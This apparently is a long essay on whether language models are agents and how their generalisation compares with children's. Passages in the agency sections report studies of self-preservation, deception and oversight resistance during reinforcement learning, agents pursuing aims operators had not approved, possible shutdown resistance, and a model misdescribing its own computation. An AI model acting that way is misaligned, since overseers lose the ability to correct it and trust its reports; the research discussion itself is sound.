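The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defined having beliefs and desires in terms of how people predict behaviour. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance treats a system as rational, working out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever best serves those wants. On Dennett's view, a system really has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts a great deal of what it does.

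Dennett's method of predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires seems to work on anything. If we say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we can correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excluded the lectern because the method adds nothing to what we already know about it. Robert Nozick objected that Martians with perfect physics could predict everything people do without mentioning beliefs, so perhaps beliefs exist only for observers who know less. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a real pattern. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares with any of countless finger movements, and the market reacts to all of them the same way.

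A thermostat barely qualifies as an agent. It has about half a dozen states that resemble beliefs, and none of them is specifically about heat, because engineers could attach the same mechanism to a water tank. Dennett imagined giving it eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel. With each addition, the mechanism could do fewer other jobs, and it becomes more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about this particular room. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on AI safety, concludes that people should debate how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent rather than whether it "is" one.

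Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the flow perfectly, but it would do nothing different in a wider pipe. In their main example, a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

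0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice changes, so that the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 25% of the time. The two chances swap. If the mouse learns about the new ice and starts to choose left, this is good evidence that it had been going right in order to get the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test because it would keep turning on the heater even if someone had converted the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they conclude that a network trained by reinforcement learning generally fails the test once it is fixed after training, but the training process passes.

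A stricter definition comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, who set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system itself produces the boundary between it and its surroundings. A gas in a container fails because the container holds it together.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. A kitten whose mother warms it fails.
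- Normativity: the system regulates what it does by norms that its own organisation creates. The tremor of Parkinson's disease fails because the movements serve no such norm, although the person's body produces them.

They express the second condition with three equations:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S)

Here, S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each affects the other under a set of conditions Q. The asymmetry is in the last line, which means that the system sometimes changes p, one part of those conditions. For example, someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it are subject to the same physics on the way down, but the diver's own muscles caused the change from standing on rock to falling through air.

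A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces its parts and its membrane, the bacterium powers its own swimming, and it would fall apart without food. The table applies the three definitions to four systems. The entries for language models in the first two columns extend the definitions to new cases.

| System | Predictable from goals | Adapts if its actions have different effects | Maintains itself by its own norms |
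|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, within a narrow range | Mostly no, though evolution would | Yes |
| Thermostat | Barely | No, though its designers would | No |
| Base model | Characters in its text often are, the model much less so | No, though its developers would | No |
| Model with tools | Yes, on many tasks | Often, if the change shows up in its context | No |

If a familiar sugar became poisonous, a single bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, though over many generations natural selection would favour cells that avoided it. So the bacterium, the standard example of an agent under the third definition, fits the second definition poorly, while a model with tools fits it fairly well.

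That last verdict is open to dispute because the model's weights are fixed. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people adapt when told that their actions have new effects. A language model can also respond to such information. For example, a good programming agent will free up disk space some other way if it is told in its instructions that the "delete" command now only archives files. A sceptic could reply that its policy hasn't changed, since the same weights would always have produced that response to that text. Whether the model adapts depends on what counts as one episode. It adapts if each attempt at a task is an episode and lessons from earlier attempts stay in the context, but it follows one fixed policy if the whole run is a single episode. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can give different results depending on which variables a researcher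 includes.

### The argument from passive prediction

A common argument against machine agency has three premises:

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. Predicting is not acting.
3. An agent has to act.

The first premise fits the training of a base model, but reinforcement learning rewards a model for what its answers achieve. The second is false whenever something acts on the prediction. If software runs each command that a model predicts, then predicting a command is the same event as giving it. Kulveit and colleagues describe every token in a conversation as a very small action. They also distinguish having a tangible body from being physically situated, which means interacting with some part of the universe, and they consider a language model embodied in the latter sense.

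*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026) defends something like the second premise. Keshet argues that a model turns an input into probabilities, and that drawing a token at random from them is not a choice. Keshet is right that randomness adds no choice, but a model also works without randomness, when software takes the most probable token every time. If a model chooses anything, it does so in computing the probabilities. Calling this computation a mapping from inputs to outputs doesn't rule out choice, because Nozick's Martians could describe a stockbroker in the same way.

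Keshet's main subject is moral responsibility, which in his view requires a system to own its commitments and act on reasons. A bacterium pursues goals without doing either, so a model could also pursue goals without being responsible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It discusses Grindrod's argument that a model's words can refer to things because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The overview points out that even if this is true, it doesn't show that the model uses the mapping intentionally. This is a good reason not to infer a mind from meaningful sentences, but the first two definitions of agency don't rely on that inference.

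A related complaint is that a model only reacts. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, note that it does nothing until a prompt arrives and then follows a fixed, if probabilistic, path to its output. They accept that a model becomes less passive when it processes its own earlier output, particularly inside agent software. In the diver example's terms, a programming agent that installs a new tool has changed p, because its later commands will have different effects.

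### The argument from self-maintenance

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology:

1. A genuine agent sets its own goals.
2. Only a system that makes and maintains itself can do this, because its basic goal, to go on existing, comes from the system and not from anyone else.
3. A language model does not make or maintain itself, and people supply its objectives.

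Barandiaran and Almendros reach the same conclusion by applying the three conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity to ChatGPT. People keep it running, and it is hard to say whether the individual would be the text being processed, the trained network, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. Nothing ChatGPT does is necessary for its survival, so it has no norms of its own. Training on human writing gives its output the structure of purposeful behaviour, but they see no concern in ChatGPT about whether it succeeds.

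The third premise is largely true, but some of the evidence for it is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. A programming agent that receives an error message now usually looks for the cause without the user's help. Jaeger held that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems, yet current models routinely turn vague requests into workable plans.

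The first premise is mistaken because a system can pursue a goal that came from something else. Natural selection gave the bacterium its attraction to sugar, and parents and teachers give children many of their aims. Jaeger could reply that the bacterium's goal is its own because the bacterium dies if it fails, whereas nothing happens to a model if its program doesn't run. This difference explains why sugar is good for the bacterium and why it is hard to say that anything is good for a model, but both can still steer towards an outcome.

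As for the second premise, people have many goals that do nothing for their survival. Barandiaran and Almendros account for such goals by suggesting that a person's habits form a network that sustains itself through activity and has its own norms, such as a philosopher's wish to write a good article. A trained model's tendencies may resemble habits, but they don't fade without use because the stored weights stay the same. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living organisms, so a machine that had to find its own power and replace its own parts might qualify, but no current language model has to do this.

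*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) treats goals from outside as mainly a practical problem. Wen describes a "grounded-agency gap", the inability of current systems to form and revise their own objectives. Even AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, has only "simulated agency" in Wen's view, because the rules of the game fixed what counted as winning. In a laboratory, where success is less clearly defined, a robot told to finish a test efficiently might respond to an acidic mixture by quickly pouring in a strong base, splashing corrosive liquid. Wen proposes using active inference to build preferences, such as avoiding spills, into the system itself. However, someone would still have to supply those preferences, so people would still be providing the goals in a different form.

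### The argument from the lack of a lasting self

Another objection is that nothing in a language model lasts long enough to have a goal. An agent has to keep a goal while working towards it, but a model with fixed weights retains nothing from one run to the next. The notes and transcripts that carry a task forward are outside the model.

Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions. The comparison weakens the objection more than it supports it, because Leonard hunts one man for the whole film, and they themselves say that his notes restore his lost agency.

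The objection depends on treating the model alone as the candidate for agency. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt. It describes an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, keeps track of the task and calls the model again. The harness can store a goal for as long as it runs.

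Still, the result differs from an animal because developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each with a different goal, or replace the model halfway through a task while the goal stays in the notes. Only a record and an unfinished task persist, which is less than most people mean by a self. That is enough to meet the first two definitions of agency but not the third.

Pezzulo and Levin compare agents by how far their goals extend in space and time. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person may work to stabilise food prices in the next century. A model with a harness is unusual by this measure because it can start work on a plan for the next century within seconds, but stops as soon as the harness software stops calling it.

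### Models that play characters

Some researchers attribute the goals that appear in a model's output to the characters it writes rather than to the model itself. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, popularized this view. If a story opens with a jewel thief, a base model may write a character who plans a robbery and changes the plan when a guard appears. If the text opens like a police report, the same weights may produce an honest detective. The intentional stance is useful for predicting what the thief and the detective will do, but much less useful for predicting the model, which will continue either text.

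In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues used a game of twenty questions to show how a character can differ from the system that produces it. A person playing the game chooses an object at the start. A model plays a character who has an object in mind, but the model itself may answer every question without having settled on one. If the user asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

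This view fits base models best. Post-training teaches a model to produce one character, a helpful assistant, in most conversations, which makes that character's aims a fairly good guide to what the model will do. A character's aims also matter a great deal once its words have real effects. For example, a model playing a thief could move real money if it were connected to a bank's computers.

Language models aren't the only systems that simulate. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an essay based mostly on Kulveit's ideas, points out that people constantly simulate other minds, including how those minds simulate others. People still have their own goals, so being a simulator doesn't prevent a system from being an agent.

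### Looking for goals in behaviour

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two. It estimates how well a model could do on a whole task from how well it does on the parts, then compares the estimate with the model's actual result. For example, a model that succeeds at each of three independent steps 90% of the time should complete all three about 73% of the time, so a score of 50% would suggest that it wasn't fully using its abilities. Most of the models tested fell short in this way on some tasks, especially those that required gathering information. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how current models would do.

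*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared a language model's moves across a grid towards a goal with the best possible moves. The model did worse on harder grids, but changes that left the difficulty the same had little effect. The researchers then trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's activity. The probes recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. After the model had reasoned in text, its activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

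An internal record of the goal's location is much better evidence of agency than a lectern staying in place. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. A more convincing test would be to change the recorded location and see whether the model heads for the new one.

Long tasks are harder to explain without some kind of goal pursuit. As of late 2026, models with tools often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although Barandiaran and Almendros warned that errors could accumulate disastrously with no person involved. To finish such tasks, models must either make very few mistakes or correct many of those they make. Pezzulo and Levin take from William James the idea that intelligence means reaching a fixed goal by variable means. A programming agent that tries a third repair after two have failed fits this description well.

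In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had pursued aims their operators had not approved. Jaeger wrote that an algorithm always acts on behalf of an agent or does not act at all. In such a case, Jaeger's claim can be true only in the weak sense that people built the system and set it running.

### The loop or the rewards

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2023) predicted that models would become more agentic if they could sense the results of their actions, and described how training on prediction alone might make them so. Suppose a model finds a very good explanation of a formula. Users learn it and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training text for the next model. If that model performs the same internal computation, it will predict this text well, so training will strengthen the computation.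 Over time, training would favour computations that had made the world's text more like their own predictions. The essay calls these consequences speculative, and says that the model need not "want" anything for them to occur.

Models have become much better at pursuing goals since then, and they now receive the results of their actions through tools, which fits the prediction. But developers also greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and the models improved in most other ways. The best evidence would come from cases where only the loop or only the rewards changed.

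The first agent programs are a rough example of adding a loop without new rewards. From March 2023, projects such as AutoGPT gave existing models a stored goal, notes and tools, and ran them repeatedly. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, language models still scored far below people on tests of agents. Receiving the results of their actions was evidently not enough for the models of that period to match people, though their limited abilities may have mattered as much as the lack of suitable training.

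*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, 2026) followed OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The study measured how often the model showed behaviours such as self-preservation, acquiring resources, deception and resisting oversight. Researchers call these behaviours instrumental because they would help with almost any goal.

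| Stage of training | Rate of instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, after training on example answers | 25.0% |
| Near step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

Preliminary results for a version with 32 billion parameters also showed a fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore did not steadily increase such behaviour, and a test at step 200 would have been very misleading about the finished model. The models that judged the answers agreed only moderately, and the result covers one family of models and one benchmark. It also doesn't show that the final model pursued goals less, since a model could get better at its assigned task while showing less power-seeking behaviour.

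Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or mostly makes the base model's existing abilities more reliable. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, a method that learns only from final outcomes may need exponentially many rewarded attempts to improve much on the base model. For instance, a base model that solves a problem once in a million tries will hardly ever receive a reward. If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing behaviour, much of a model's ability to pursue goals came from text written by and about people pursuing goals, and reinforcement learning made that ability more reliable.

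The rewards therefore seem to explain more of the change since 2023 than the loop alone, although a model can hardly complete a long task without a loop. None of this evidence tests the more unusual part of Kulveit's prediction, that a model trained only to predict would learn to change the world. An experiment could train two copies of a base model by prediction alone over many rounds, one on text that its own outputs had influenced and the other on text that a different model had influenced. If only the first learned to steer the text towards what it could predict, the loop would be the likely cause.

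### Safety without a living body

Jaeger argues that debate about AI should focus on the dangers of today's narrow systems, because true artificial agency is extremely unlikely. This argument relies on a definition of agency that is too strict for judging safety, because a system that competently pursues a harmful aim can do damage whether or not the aim is its own in the biological sense.

Self-preservation doesn't require a metabolism. Kenton and colleagues note that a system might try to preserve itself or gain resources because doing so helps it reach other goals. A programming agent can't finish its program if someone switches it off, so an agent that planned far enough ahead might resist for that reason alone. An animal's tendency to stay alive is built in, while a model's tendency to preserve itself would depend on its training and its task. Developers may therefore have more influence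 over this tendency in models, and Alparslan's results suggest that further training can reduce such behaviour as well as increase it.

The test of changed effects can also reveal aims that nobody intended. A system that recommends content might push people towards extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. To prevent this, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, point out that such a model usually learns from past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations change people. If people reacted to recommendations differently, the user model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system could therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though it is no longer rewarded for real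 clicks.

Safety testers also need to test a model together with the software and tools it will use. The same weights might only answer questions in a chat window, but pursue a goal for days when given a harness, stored notes and access to other computers. A test of the model alone could miss this, just as a doctor who took away Leonard's notes would learn little about what he would do next. If Keshet is right that models can't bear moral responsibility, the people who train them, connect them to tools and run them remain responsible.

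## What the differences imply for generalisation

A learner generalises when it does well at something it has not met before. People who say that brains generalise better than transformers may mean that brains need less data, or that they cope better with new combinations of familiar parts or with tasks unlike any they have practised. A system can be weak in one of these respects and strong in another. The best models of late 2026 were trained on far more text than a child hears, yet they solve some unfamiliar puzzles more efficiently than most adults.

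### A child's words and a model's words

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which estimates that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Recent models use even more. Kimi K2's developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is about 11.6 trillion words, or about 116,000 times 100 million.

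The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because Kimi K2 also learned programming and far more facts than any child does. A fairer test is to give a model as many words as a child hears and examine it on what a child learns from them. The BabyLM challenge has done this every year since 2023, with teams training models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track.

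The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses sentence pairs such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the best-scoring entries, the organisers' baseline models and related studies. The top model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%.

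The gap is modest for common grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models trained on 100 million words do about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on vastly more text. Learning ordinary grammar evidently doesn't require most of a large model's extra data.

Rarer constructions are harder for language models. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would say "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Children rarely make this mistake, even though most questions they hear fit both rules. Models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat chance on such questions, and more data within that range did not help. Bazin and colleagues note that children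 reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

Small models also do poorly on everyday knowledge. On EWoK, a test of such knowledge in which guessing scores 50%, the best entry trained on 100 million words had reached only 59.5% when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared.

The challenge's rules give models one advantage over children. Since 2025 they have allowed ten passes through the text, so a model can process a billion words in total, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers argued in 2024 that people can also go back to their memories of language, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify this claim. Nobody has shown that children replay whole sentences anything like ten times, although the hippocampus does replay recent experiences.

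### Why children might need less

One explanation is that children have richer data than language models. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that the human senses can produce about 2 gigabytes of information a second. At four bytes per token, Kimi K2's whole training text comes to 62 terabytes. The senses would produce that much in less than nine hours, so by this measure the model has less data than a child.

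Much of what the senses take in is repetitive, though, and children can learn to talk without much of it. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman reported that blind children learn language with little delay. Adding pictures has not helped BabyLM models. In the 2025 round, the only team that trained on both images and text scored 49.0 on the language tasks, while the organisers' two image-and-text models scored 54.7 and 55.8. GPT-2, trained on text alone, scored 55.4. But Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image features they supplied may have held the models back, and captioned photographs provide much less than a child gets from interacting with real things.

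Children also influence what they hear. A toddler who points at a dog hears the word for it when it is useful. Tosato and colleagues argue that a model can learn actively only if its own actions select its training data, and that letting a model with frozen weights act isn't enough.

The 2025 BabyLM round had a separate track for interaction. The winning model wrote endings for stories, and a larger model rewarded them for coherence, readability and creativity. The winner scored 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly less than GPT-2 trained on plain text, and Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary training. But the winner could not choose what to learn about, as a toddler does by pointing, so the result provides little evidence about that kind of interaction. Experiments on the order of the training material come closer to testing it. Texts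 that researchers arranged from easy to hard brought no consistent benefit, but orders based on the model's own predictions had a substantial effect. According to the BabyLM page, the organisers moved images and interaction into the main tracks in 2026, so teams can now combine them with other methods.

A third possibility is that evolution has already done much of the learning. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out that many animals can do a great deal soon after birth. The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so it can encode only compact rules for wiring. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggested that it favours rules that are useful in many situations over rules that fit only one.

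In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this in artificial networks by having a small network generate the weights of a much larger one. Before any training of its own, the larger network could perform almost as well as a fully trained one. On complex problems, it also transferred what it knew to new tasks more effectively. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths took a similar approach to language, first training a network on many artificial languages so that it could learn new ones from a few examples. When they then trained it on English speech to children, it did only slightly better than an ordinary network. An inherited bias can therefore greatly reduce the data a network needs, but nobody has yet found one that does so for English.

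Finally, the learning method itself may be wasteful. Bazin and colleagues observe that models trained to fill in hidden words, using the words on both sides, do better on grammar than models trained to predict the next word. But the 2025 results suggest that something other than the choice of training task matters more. Charpentier and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-BERT, a transformer that learns from both tasks. The versions that spent about 94%, 50% and 6% of their training on next-word prediction scored 62.0, 62.7 and 63.0, all well ahead of GPT-2's 55.4. GPT-BERT differs from GPT-2 in its attention and in how it rescales its vectors, and it was trained with a much higher learning rate and larger batches.

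Results from 2026 also favour changes in design. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* describes a model with modified attention that beat GPT-2 on eight of nine benchmarks. In the 10-million-word track, having the model also predict its own next internal state raised its BLiMP score by 1.9 points, though that version also had 11% more parameters. Better scores did not make the models more childlike, as another version learned words in an order unrelated to that of children.

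The BabyLM results thus suggest that details of architecture and training explain part of the problem, and that the choice between next-word prediction and filling in hidden words explains little of it. The source of the text seems to matter less than one might expect. GPT-2 did equally well on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. The experiments on images and interaction were too crude to rule out either as a factor.

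BabyLM models also lack a kind of fast learning. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing them with prompts alone, without further training for each task, but concluded that models trained on so little text don't develop robust in-context learning. They cite the finding that induction heads form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 19 to 38 times as many words as a child encounters. A large model with this ability can learn to translate Kalamang from one grammar book and some example sentences. Its training is perhaps better compared with evolution and childhood together than with childhood alone, since both slowly produce a fast learner. The comparison is loose because a model's weights also store facts, for which a genome has little room.

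### New combinations of familiar parts

Anyone who knows how to skip and what "twice" means can skip twice without practice. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that nothing built into neural networks makes them generalise this way. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni supported this argument with an experiment in which they trained recurrent networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Networks trained on "jump" only by itself correctly translated about 1% of the commands that combined it with other words.

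Five years later, Lake and Baroni obtained very different results from a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters by changing only its training. In each training episode, the network received a few examples from a new artificial language and had to interpret new phrases in it. For example, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green circle, and "fep" that the previous item appears three times. "Dax fep" would then mean three red circles, and "wif fep" three green ones. The meanings changed from one episode to the next, so the network could succeed only by working them out from the examples and combining them.

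When 25 people took a similar test with 14 examples to study, they gave the expected answer about 81% of the time, compared with about 82% for the transformer. The transformer also made some of the same errors as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle, although Lake and Baroni had included such errors in its training answers. It still failed at combinations that required longer answers than it had practised.

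This is good evidence against the claim that a transformer can't combine parts systematically, but weaker evidence about how people learn to do so, because the network was trained on 100,000 artificial languages and children are not. Lake and Baroni suggested that ordinary life may provide similar practice, since children constantly meet new words and soon have to use them in new sentences. For large language models, the variety of the training text may have the same effect.

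### Fractured representations

A network can give the right outputs while organising its knowledge badly. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2025 that the usual way of training networks tends to produce what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network computes the same thing in several separate places, and entangled if changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones.

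Kumar and colleagues took their evidence from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by calculating the colour at every point. They took a network that draws a skull and trained a second network with the same structure to reproduce the picture by gradient descent, the usual method. The two pictures were almost identical. In the network that people had bred, varying one weight opened and closed the mouth and varying another made an eye wink, while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the trained network, changing a single weight generally distorted the skull in ways that made no visual sense.

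If large models have the same fault, they might do well on familiar inputs but fail on new ones, because correcting one copy would leave the others unchanged. Kumar and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis. They had compared a few tiny networks, and the bred ones had been selected over a long search by people who were good at spotting sensible changes.

Evidence from larger networks is mixed, and little of it tests the hypothesis directly. The transformer that Vafa's team trained on planetary orbits looks fractured, because no single formula described its force predictions. But gradient descent did find a single law after Liu's team changed details of the design, so it doesn't inevitably produce fracture, at least for simple physics.

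In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that it shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did. It also reused parts of its addition circuit in texts that didn't look like sums. But it added two numbers by several parallel routes, one estimating the size of the answer and another working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one rather than the routes it had used.

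The evidence mostly points to training, including the data and how developers present it, rather than the transformer architecture as the cause of failures on new combinations. No one has yet shown that fractured representations explain a particular failure of a current language model. One could test this by finding a fact that a model stores in several places, correcting only one copy, and checking whether the remaining errors match what the other copies would produce.

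### Unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns tasks it could not have prepared for. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. Between two and ten people tried each one, so a typical person might not be able to solve them all.

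OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* presented such failures on easy puzzles as strong evidence that human-level AI was not close. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 95.0% for the model of that name in September 2026, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 95.8% in November.

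ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the aim and plan how to reach it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people can solve all of the games. The leading models scored under 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026.

Scores since then depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI argued every test measures a model together with its setup, while ARC Prize wanted the same conditions for every company. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups.

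| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | – |

The November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra are ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The score for Claude comes from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

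ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with reasoning effort set to low, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one. The weights were the same, so most of the failures at low effort came from losing track of earlier work rather than from an inability to learn the games. The adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because people remember what they were just thinking.

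GPT-6 Astra also learned from little experience. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. In the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

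Some of the progress may reflect practice at this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize noted in 2025 that Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for the grids in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. This suggests that the training data included such puzzles. Practice can't supply the rules of hidden games, but it can teach a model how such games tend to work, just as people learn this from years of playing games.

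### The argument for missing parts

In December 2025, Rao and colleagues cited ARC-AGI-2 to argue that language models lack important parts of the brain. They wrote that models that reason step by step generalise poorly when they must infer a hidden rule from a few examples, and fail at simple puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. As a remedy, they proposed separate networks to predict the world and choose actions, along with a compositional hierarchy and episodic memory.

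Within a year, models had gone from 37.6% to more than 95% on the same test. If they did so without the proposed parts, the earlier failures were not a sign that those parts were missing. It is hard to tell whether they did, because OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture. The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist said only that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would also fit a model with additional ordinary layers. The machine-learning writer Raschka, who reviews what is known, thinks looping is likely but attributes most of the improvement to better training methods and data.

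Looping would be a form of recurrence, so Astra may be more like a brain than earlier models in that respect. Nothing disclosed suggests that it has a separate network for choosing actions or sends itself efference copies. Brain-like features may also do little to improve a model's performance. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's brain-like division into fast and slow modules contributed little to its score on the first ARC test.

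The ARC-AGI-3 results do support Rao and colleagues' argument about memory. Keeping earlier reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%, as one would expect if a record of past events matters for solving new problems. But ordinary software supplied that record, with no change to the network. Training in interactive environments may likewise have provided some of the benefits they sought from actions. Their argument is therefore stronger as a list of useful functions than as a design for the network. The scores have no bearing on their concerns about energy use and interpretability.

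### Real work

High scores on unfamiliar games have not carried over fully to professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the way to that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

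The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are mostly failures of judgement. In an ARC game, the environment responds to every move and the player finds out when a level is complete, whereas nothing in a half-finished research report shows whether its main finding is interesting. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

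The training objective is a plausible cause. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so models get much more practice at solving problems with checkable answers than at deciding which questions are worth answering. Another plausible cause is lack of experience. An Epoch employee has had months of feedback from colleagues on similar reports, while a model with fixed weights starts each task with only the feedback included in its instructions. Epoch's results can't separate these causes, and the sample is small, with six models tested on one organisation's tasks.

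The architecture is a less likely explanation, because the models differed so much even though all of them are presumably transformers. The 17-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 must come from something their developers did differently, but neither company has disclosed enough to show what. A better test would be to give one model several months of an employee's drafts and the comments on them, first in its context and then as training data. If either version reached the employees' standard, a lack of experience would explain the original shortfall.
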